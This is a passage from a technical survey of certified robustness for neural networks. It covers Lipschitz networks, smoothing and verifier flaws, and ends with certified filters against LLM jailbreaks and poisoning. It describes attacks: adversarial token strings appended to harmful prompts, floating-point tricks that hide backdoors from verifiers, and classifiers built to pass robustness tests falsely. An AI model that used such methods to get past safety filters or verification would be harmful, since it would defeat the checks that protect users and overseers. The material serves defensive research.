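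The Laplace-bridged method runs the network once on the original image instead of running it on noisy copies. It treats the network as linear around that image, except for the final step that turns scores into probabilities. This lets it estimate how noise would spread the scores, and it then draws its random samples from a simple distribution over class probabilities. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

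But smoothing noise is large, and a network can be far from linear over such distances. In an earlier example, the margin was 1 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which has zero slope at x = 0. A linear approximation there predicts that noise never changes the answer, but noise with σ = 1 changes it 16% of the time. The method's confidence bound covers sampling error but not this approximation error. The paper gives a separate theoretical argument that its certificates are valid, and unlike ordinary smoothing certificates, they depend on that argument.

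### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Another way to certify ℓ2 radii takes only one pass and involves no chance. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change of its input. Suppose the margin m against some rival class has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. Then for every perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − K‖δ‖₂

so the margin stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below m(x)/K. The certified radius is the smallest such value over all rival classes. For a linear classifier, K is the length of the weight vector, which gives the formula from the first section again.

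Many designs keep the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores at 1. The margin, which is the difference between two scores, then has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. If the scores are 5.1 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", the margin is 2.1 and the radius against "dog" is 2.1/√2 ≈ 1.48.

For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. In the toy network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), which stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The last layer subtracts one neuron from the other, and its constant is also √2. So K is at most 2, and the margin of 2.5 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.25. The true distance to the decision boundary is about 1.27.

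The bound is so good here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In most networks it is far too loose. If one layer triples x₁ and shrinks x₂ to a third, and the next does the opposite, the two cancel and the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 9. Small errors also multiply, so overestimating the constant of each of 32 layers by 10% makes the bound 21 times too large.

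Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Any product of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Training is hard because an ordinary gradient step makes the matrix no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted weights at every step, which took so much computation that most of these networks stayed small.

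### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) rotate the orthogonal matrices slightly at each training step, replacing each matrix X with X·exp(A). Here A is a small matrix in which entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs, and the exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but for a small A they can use I + A + ½A², where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, using this approximation for a rotation of 0.03 radians changes lengths by about one part in ten million. Once per epoch, they remove the accumulated errors with an exact correction.

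The network also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at the edges, preserves lengths only if its small grid of weights has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in various directions, which lets neighbouring parts of the picture interact without changing lengths. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Instead of using a ReLU, which loses information about negative values, the network takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels.

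The largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two ℓ2 radii on ImageNet. The model for radius 36/255 (about 0.14) has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the model for radius 1.0 has 41.0% and 22.4%.

LipNeXt's gain over earlier Lipschitz networks is clear at radius 1.0, where the best earlier result was 14.2%. At radius 36/255, the 86-million-parameter BRONet had already certified 40.7% using generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use, and 37.6% without them.

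Certified accuracy kept rising as models grew, mainly as they became wider. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1.0, widening a 32-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10, a model with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42).

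### The approaches compared

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the polytope method on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 perturbations. They took the largest networks that Wong and colleagues had released, small ResNets trained with several budgets, and smoothed a network with the same architecture. The smoothed network had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. With a 110-layer ResNet as the base classifier, smoothing gave higher certified accuracy at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute the result for the small network to over-regularisation by polytope training.

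The table shows each approach on the largest dataset where it has achieved useful results. Certified accuracies are directly comparable only between rows with the same dataset, norm and radius.

| Approach | Norm and radius | Guarantee | Dataset | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Cost per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope training, single ResNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Deterministic | CIFAR-10 | 53.9% | 68.3% | At least 3,072 passes for the exact bound |
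| Interval and attack training (CC-Dist) | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Deterministic | ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 14.0% | 28.2% | Up to 10 minutes of branch and bound |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 trained on noise | ℓ2, 1.0 | Probabilistic | ImageNet | 37% | 57% | 100,000 passes |
| Smoothing, diffusion model and BEiT-large | ℓ2, 1.0 | Probabilistic | ImageNet | 54.3% | 77.1% | 10,000 passes through both networks |
| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 1.0 | Deterministic | ImageNet | 22.4% | 41.0% | 1 pass |
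| LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | Deterministic | ImageNet | 41.2% | 57.0% | 1 pass |

Smoothing is well ahead at radius 1.0 on ImageNet. The noise-trained ResNet-50 from 2019 certifies 37% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, a far larger network. Smoothing also leads at radius 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Cohen and colleagues' classifier certified 49% at radius 0.5, and any image certified at that radius is also certified at 36/255, so the classifier certifies at least 49% there.

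LipNeXt needs much less computation to certify an image. One pass gives both the label and the radius, so certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images takes half as many passes as the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues needed for one image, although each pass through a two-billion-parameter network takes longer.

Hu and colleagues also argue that even a 0.1% failure probability makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take far more noisy copies. The second claim is too strong. With 100,000 copies, 90% agreement and σ = 0.5, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. A user who can't accept any chance of failure still needs a deterministic method.

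All the certified methods are far behind the best empirical defences. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 41.78% is 33.5 points below the top RobustBench model's accuracy under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 39 points lower. A stronger attack might narrow the gap in robust accuracy, but it wouldn't change the gap in clean accuracy, which is measured on unperturbed images.

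## Can a certified classifier still be fooled?

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images whose labels they know. A deployed classifier receives images that someone may already have altered by any method, and it runs on hardware that rounds numbers. Several attacks exploit these differences, and most succeed without contradicting any theorem.

### Attacks outside the threat model

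A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make self-driving cars read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If a patch covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 43, far beyond the radius of 3.0 at which reported ImageNet results usually stop.

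Rotating a photograph by a small angle changes many pixels by large amounts. Researchers have certified classifiers against rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel values, but such a certificate covers only rotations.

The attacker may not need a visible change. A change within the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in those results. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used changes that were large in ℓ2 length but hard to see to produce wrongly labelled images with strong certificates.

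Their Shadow Attack puts no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. It searches for a perturbation δ and a wrong label that minimise

L(x + δ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

L is low when the classifier gives the wrong label confidently. C penalises large average changes to any colour channel, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The weights λ set the balance between these terms. The resulting perturbation is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which is hard to notice even though it is large in the ℓ2 norm.

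Against a smoothed classifier, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies, so the search tends to find images whose noisy copies agree on the wrong label. In one ImageNet example, the altered image got a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. Both certificates can be true. Certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so the perturbation must have had a length of at least 0.37.

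The table gives the mean certified radius for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

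On CIFAR-10, the attack images had larger radii on average at every noise level, so requiring a larger radius would not filter them out. On ImageNet, this was true only at σ = 0.25, but the researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each image, and a full search might have found larger radii.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the small networks mislabelled and certified an average of 33% of the attack images, while they correctly labelled and certified only 28% of unaltered images. At 2/255, the paper's text gives the attack a success rate of roughly 15%, but its table implies 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones. These figures don't seem to exclude images that the networks mislabelled before the attack. Networks trained for 8/255 mislabel about half of all unaltered images, so the figures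 may overstate the attack's success.

### Detection at test time

Wong and Kolter's test for new images flags every input without a certificate at size ε, and they promised that the test would have "zero false negatives". Mangal and colleagues state this kind of guarantee as a theorem: if x has a certificate and the attacker produced x by changing the original image by at most ε, the original has the same label as x.

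The theorem covers only originals within ε of the input, and it guarantees a correct label only if the classifier labelled the original correctly. A classifier on the number line shows what happens when either condition fails. It labels numbers above 0 "cat" and numbers below 0 "dog". If ε is 0.5, an input has a certificate when it is more than 0.5 away from 0.

- A cat at 0.3 has the right label. An attacker moves it to −0.2, where the classifier answers "dog". This input has no certificate, so the test flags it, as promised.
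- A cat at 1.0 has the right label. An attacker ignores the budget and moves it to −0.6, where "dog" has a certificate. The test accepts it.
- A cat at −0.2 has the wrong label from the start, and the test flags it. An attacker moves it to −0.6, which is within the budget, and the test now accepts it.

In the last case, a permitted perturbation turns a flagged mistake into an accepted one. The classifier's label doesn't change, so the theorem still holds, but the user gets a wrong answer with a certificate.

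An input at −0.6 could also be an unaltered dog. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this problem "detection without distinction". Wrong labels and altered inputs can also have certificates. Their extreme example is a randomised classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify each of its answers at radius 0.34, including the wrong ones.

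The two papers don't contradict each other. The detection theorem assumes that the attacker can't change an input by more than ε, which the certificate can't confirm. Under that assumption, the test catches every attack that changes a correct label. On difficult datasets, though, classifiers mislabel many inputs even without an attack. SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mislabels 45% of unaltered images.

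The test also raises many false alarms. SortNet certifies only 42% of the images, so the test would flag almost a quarter of SortNet's correct answers. Because so many harmless images lack a certificate, a missing one is weak evidence of an attack, even though Cullen and colleagues argue that it may be the only reliable information a user gets.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

The proofs use exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. In the 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the order of addition can change the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

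A neural network and its verifier both add up thousands of numbers per layer. If the margin at the worst permitted input is tiny, rounding in these sums can change its sign. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just certify it. Then they found the permitted input with the lowest margin and changed it randomly by about one part in five million, hoping that rounding would push the margin below zero.

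Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of the same network arithmetic, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. CROWN's looser bound gave some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for them. Jia and Rinard then designed a network for which CROWN's certificates were also false.

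In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found an adversarial example for each unmodified MNIST image they tested, measured its distance from the original, and ran a verifier on the original at exactly that distance. A sound verifier should never certify an image in this test. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a very small network, and a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on an ordinary one.

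Rounding can make even the formula for linear classifiers, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂, fail. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a perturbation with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 fooled a classifier whose computed radius was 333.6087764918925. Across 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images. But the computer also rounds when it measures the perturbation. When the researchers required the perturbation's length to be provably within the computed radius, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%.

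Both groups looked for failures at the limit of what the verifier could certify. Most test images are probably not that close to the limit, so rounding is unlikely to have changed published certified accuracies much. However, an attacker can search for inputs that are close to it.

A sound repair for rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up throughout the calculation. Some bound-propagation verifiers already do this. With this rounding, Jin and colleagues' attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't sound, because the rounding error depends on the network and the data. Jin and colleagues built linear classifiers with errors as large as 1,000.

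### The network that actually runs

A verifier that rounds carefully gives a valid bound for the network as a mathematical function. But the deployed network is a program that does its own rounding, and its results can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images it handles at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that an attacker who supplies the network can use this difference to hide a backdoor.

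One backdoor attack started from Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network and added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. This neuron outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and further neurons use its output to switch the backdoor on or off. One version of the network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version responded to the order of addition. On the same graphics card and software, its accuracy was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

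Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 test images. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all ten caught the easiest and missed the hardest. The hardest did not switch on in any of the eight deployment environments tested, but nothing rules out an environment where it would.

No general fix exists yet. If a deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. Its interval bounds are then valid for the real program. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to a coarse grid of values, so that rounding the result to the grid removes any small error. Both fixes limit how engineers can run the network.

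### Rounding errors in smoothing

Smoothing has a different numerical problem. Its proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of neighbouring images. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can destroy this overlap.

Suppose an input is the single number a = 210/255. The computer adds noise and rounds the result to a number x. Subtracting a from x and then adding it back almost always gives exactly x. If x is instead a noisy copy of 0, the same calculation gives exactly x only about 46% of the time. A base classifier can use this difference to distinguish noisy copies of a from noisy copies of 0.

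Voráček and Hein built a classifier that returns 1 when the calculation gives x back and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing certified the answer 1 within a radius of 1.26 around the input a. But the smoothed classifier returns 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 away from a.

In an image, these small traces add up over thousands of values. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image, there is another image within two pixel levels that could have produced a given noisy copy of the first with a chance of at most about two in ten million. They used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The classifier had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with a normal one to pass a robustness test on images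 it had seen in advance.

The repair rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of values before passing it to the base classifier. It also draws the rounded values directly from integer random numbers instead of relying on an imperfect generator of normal noise. This reduced the false radius of 1.26 to 0.6, which is valid.

For the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the sound method changed certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point. When all images shared the same noise, it took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. With new noise for every image, it took 31.7 seconds. Sharing noise is fine for a fixed test set, but in a deployed service, an attacker who learned the stored noise could choose an image to suit it, and the probability guarantee would no longer apply.

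Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on smoothed MNIST classifiers, with success rates of up to 21%. This is weak evidence about rounding, because they tried 1,000 perturbations per image and counted a success if any one of them changed the outcome of a vote. The highest rate came from votes over 100 noisy copies, and it fell to 4.8% with 10,000 copies. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result, and point out that so many attempts would produce some wrong votes by chance.

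### Forced abstentions

A certified radius doesn't guarantee that the system will give an answer. Suppose "cat" gets 90% of the votes for an image and σ is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.64. After a perturbation of length 0.5, the theorem guarantees "cat" only 61% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure gives an answer only if one class gets at least 67 of 100 votes, so in this worst case it would abstain almost nine times out of ten. With 10,000 noisy copies of the image instead of 100, it would nearly always answer "cat", but each prediction would take 100 times as much computation.

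Checking certificates at test time creates a similar weakness. On the number line with ε = 0.5, a cat at 0.7 has a certificate, but an attacker can move it to 0.4, where it has none. The system still labels the cat correctly but flags the input. An input needs a certified radius of at least 2ε to be sure of passing the check after an attack of size ε. In the diffusion-model results of Carlini and colleagues, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. The lower figure applies to a service that must keep answering under attacks of length 0.5.

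Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful. They suggest rejecting uncertified inputs or sending them to a person. The harm an attacker can then do depends on the application. A photo library can leave an image unlabelled, but a self-driving car must still either brake or keep going.

### Repeated queries and published radii

The failure probability of smoothing applies to each query separately. If it is 0.1%, a thousand independent queries have up to a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer, and can submit the same image repeatedly, can keep trying until one appears. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million would reduce the risk over a thousand queries to 0.1% and shrink the certified radius only slightly.

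Certified radii can also help an attacker. If an image has a certified radius of 0.64, the attacker can skip searching within that distance. Once they have found an adversarial example, the certificate for its wrong label shows how far they can move back towards the original without losing that label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack using this information produced the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

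The certificates remain valid, since the adversarial examples are all outside the certified regions. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This should help against outsiders who can only send queries, but most certified defences assume an attacker who has the weights and can therefore compute the radii.

### Is small-norm certification worth having?

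Mangal and colleagues concede that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences. They still defend the research and consider resistance to small ℓp perturbations a minimum requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses. A classifier whose prediction changes because of faint noise is relying on something other than what the image shows, even if it resists other attacks.

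They also doubt that anyone could certify that a classifier gives the same label to images that look alike, which is the broader property people want. No formula defines "looks alike". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. An ℓp limit is a crude measure of similarity, but it is exact enough to use in a proof.

Their other main argument is that certificates end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. They prove that certified accuracy, averaged over the images a classifier will be given, is a lower bound on its average accuracy under any attack within the budget. The proof assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no permitted perturbation changes an image's true class. A test set only estimates this average, but the estimate requires no assumption about which attacks exist.

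Under the same separation assumption, accuracy and robustness need not conflict. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at ε. According to a further result that Mangal and colleagues cite, such a classifier can have a Lipschitz constant that certifies every image exactly. The result doesn't show how to train such a classifier, and the clean accuracies of current certified networks suggest that doing so is hard.

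Cullen and colleagues object mainly that the word "certified" may mislead people. A buyer may take it to mean that the model is secure and stop using other protections, which would make certificates "security theater". The researchers agree that partial protection is better than none, but think complacency could cancel out the benefit.

Mangal and colleagues have the better case on the mathematics. Certified accuracy on a trusted test set is information about how a model will behave under permitted attacks, and no heuristic defence can provide it. But certification ends the cycle of attacks and defences only inside the threat model. The Shadow Attack moved outside it within about a year of Cohen and colleagues' paper, and a user who sees only one image and its certificate can't tell whether the image comes from such an attack. Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate shouldn't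 be presented as a sign that an input is genuine.

Several of their proposals would make certificates easier to judge. They ask researchers to report memory use, running time and scope for parallel computing in comparable ways. The annual verification competition does some of this for bound-based verifiers but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. They also want tests on more varied datasets, with an explanation of what a radius means for each. A ball of radius 2 around an image could contain all the other images in one dataset and none in another. To cover more threat models, they suggest combining certificates for several norms and developing new ones for other kinds of change, such as insertions and deletions in a sequence.

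Their model for better software is OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy whose developers check both the code and the proofs. Privacy researchers had to deal with rounding errors earlier. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that the last few bits of a noisy answer could reveal the private data the noise was supposed to hide.

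## Can these methods certify systems other than image classifiers?

A photograph can change by a single level in one pixel, but the smallest change to a text is a whole character or word. Gaussian noise also has no direct equivalent for words. Researchers therefore count edits, so the threat model includes every text an attacker can reach by replacing, inserting or deleting up to a certain number of words.

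The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" reverses the meaning with one edit, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning the same. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning in *AdaptDel*.

### Counting the votes that see a change

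Smoothing works for text if random masking replaces the noise. Suppose a review has 20 words, and the classifier votes on copies that each show only 4 of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces one word, 80% of the copies hide it, so they are identical to copies of the original review. At most 20% of the votes can change, so with two classes the prediction holds if the top class had more than 70% of the votes.

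For a text of n words with s visible and d replaced, the share of copies that hide every replaced word is

ρ = C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two classes, the top class needs a share above ½ + (1 − ρ). Two replaced words in the 20-word review give ρ ≈ 63%, so the top class needs about 87%. Three give ρ ≈ 49%, and then even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

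Each copy must therefore hide more than half of the text to certify even one replaced word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 70% of the tokens visible. Its theorem requires the top class to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof arrives at 2(1 − ρ). With 70% visible, ρ is 30% for a single replaced token, so the lead would have to exceed 140 percentage points. No lead can exceed 100 points, so the reported 14.6 is not a certified radius.

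### Inserted and deleted words

Masking certifies only against word replacements, because a masked copy has as many positions as the text. Huang and colleagues delete words instead. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion. If an attacker inserts a word, 90% of the copies lose it and are then equivalent to copies of the original text with words randomly deleted. A class with 70% of the original votes therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 70% = 63% of the votes. If the attacker replaces a word, the class keeps at least 60%.

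Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and stay recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. Yelp reviews average 134 words, and AdaptDel keeps about 13 words of any longer one. Varying the rate required a new proof, because inserting a word now changes the deletion rate for all the others.

With 4,000 copies per review, the mean certified radius was 0.99 words, compared with 0.75 for a fixed rate. Accuracy was 57.0%, down from 69.3% without smoothing. The paper also reports gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts inside the certified region on its datasets. Each further edit multiplies that number by roughly ten million, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude adds about four words to the radius.

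### Filling in the masked words

Pretrained language models are poorly suited to texts with most of their words missing. As denoised smoothing does for images, a method called SelfDenoise repairs the input before classification, using a language model to fill in the masked words. If that model receives only the masked text, the words it adds can't depend on the hidden ones, so the counting argument still holds.

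*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms instead. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then masks some of these, substitutes synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, and groups the resulting copies by meaning. It counts votes only from the largest group. The table gives the average radius reported in the paper, measured in replaced words, for ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples per task.

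| Task | Masking only | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Topics of news articles (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Each text needs 1,000 copies. Because looking up synonyms requires no language model, the process ran about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise.

CluCERT's radii are estimates, not strict certificates. Wang and colleagues assume that a replaced word changes only some of the votes from copies that contain it, a fraction they estimate by the top class's share of the vote. In the 20-word example, that lowers the required share from 70% to 62.5%, but an attacker who picks the most damaging word could still cut a class's share from 65% to 45%. A synonym also depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker's word can influence even the copies in which that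 word is masked. And the radius counts changes to the shortened text, although one new word in the full text could alter which words the shortening step keeps.

### Filters for harmful prompts

Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get an answer by adding a string of odd-looking tokens, one form of jailbreak. A filter that labels each prompt "harmful" or "safe" is a classifier, so it can have a certificate.

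*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the method rejects the prompt. When an attacker has appended 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the attack must fail if the filter flags that request.

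The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. A majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify at most 10 appended tokens, because the filter would have to flag more than half of them as harmful.

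The method can raise false alarms, because each extra version of a prompt it checks is another chance to flag a harmless one. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" could look harmful with its last two words erased. Certified accuracy doesn't count these errors, so a filter that flagged every prompt would score 100%. With up to 20 tokens erased, the method still accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, and the published examples are on innocuous subjects such as solar energy and Halloween.

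Tokens scattered through the prompt are harder to handle because the method must try every combination of token positions. A 20-token prompt with up to six inserted tokens requires about 60,000 filter calls. Kumar and colleagues measured 28 seconds per prompt for six inserted tokens, even with DistilBERT. No version of the certificate covers an attacker who rewords the request.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use smoothing to certify robustness to token replacement. They make copies of each prompt, randomly replace 10% of the tokens in each copy, and ask GPT-4o whether the result is harmful. On 50 AdvBench prompts, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens, with 99% confidence for each prompt.

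This took a million copies per prompt and a threshold so low that about 46 harmful-looking copies are enough to flag the prompt. The arithmetic is easiest with masking, which gave almost the same radius (2.00). If each token has a 10% chance of being masked, only 1% of copies hide two given tokens. Suppose GPT-4o flags 99.5% of the copies of a harmful prompt. After two tokens are replaced, the proof guarantees only that it will flag at least 1% − 0.5% = 0.5% of copies. That is far above the threshold, but would not be enough if the detector required a majority. In the configurations that Chen and colleagues tested, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero.

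A much larger radius would not make sense for such short prompts. According to the researchers' annotations, an attacker can replace only 2.12 tokens on average before some choice of replacements makes the request harmless. The certified radius falls further short of this limit on longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the annotated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama 3 reached only about 7.

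### Which chatbot defences are only empirical

SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the chatbot's answers are jailbroken. Its guarantee assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that real attacks lose strength gradually instead, and uses a weaker assumption estimated from data. Both guarantees depend on how the attack behaves, and an attacker can look for one that violates the assumption.

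| Defence | Status | Coverage | Model calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, appended text | Certified | Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| Erase-and-check, scattered tokens | Certified | Up to 6 inserted tokens | About 60,000 for 20 tokens |
| Smoothed GPT-4o detector | Certified, 99% confidence | 2.02 replaced tokens on average | 1,000,000 |
| RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC (faster variants of erase-and-check) | Empirical only | Attacks tried | Fewer than the exhaustive search |
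| SmoothLLM | Empirical, unless its assumption holds | Attacks that fail after k character changes | One per copy |

Filters built for production also rely on testing. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The evidence for its robustness comes from people who tried to break it. The two-stage design cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but a reduction of that size would make little difference to a method that needs a million calls.

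### Convex relaxations for transformers

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers are harder to enclose in a convex region than ReLUs. An attention layer compares every pair of words by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. If x and y each range from −1 to 1, the smallest convex region around the product xy allows any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, so the relaxation works best for very small perturbations.

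The softmax function then turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are two words and each score lies between −1 and 1, either weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately also allows both to be 0.88, a total of 1.76. As with interval bounds, ignoring how the two values are related makes the next layer's ranges too wide.

Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to transformers in 2020 and verified text classifiers with up to three layers. DeepT, a verifier from 2021, handled up to twelve layers, but these models were still small. The Llama 3 model that Chen and colleagues smoothed has eight billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. According to Wang and colleagues, traditional certification methods are hard to apply to large language models because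 of the models' size, the computation required and limited access to the weights. None of the language-model certificates above uses a convex relaxation.

### Poisoned training images

Smoothing can also defend against tampering with the training data. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker makes faint changes to a few training images and leaves their labels correct. A model trained on them then misclassifies one particular test image, which the attacker never alters.

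Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, treat the whole training set as the input to be smoothed. They add Gaussian noise to every training image, clean the images with a diffusion model, train a classifier on the result and count its label for the test image as one vote. The usual formula then gives a radius within which changes to the training set are guaranteed not to change the majority label.

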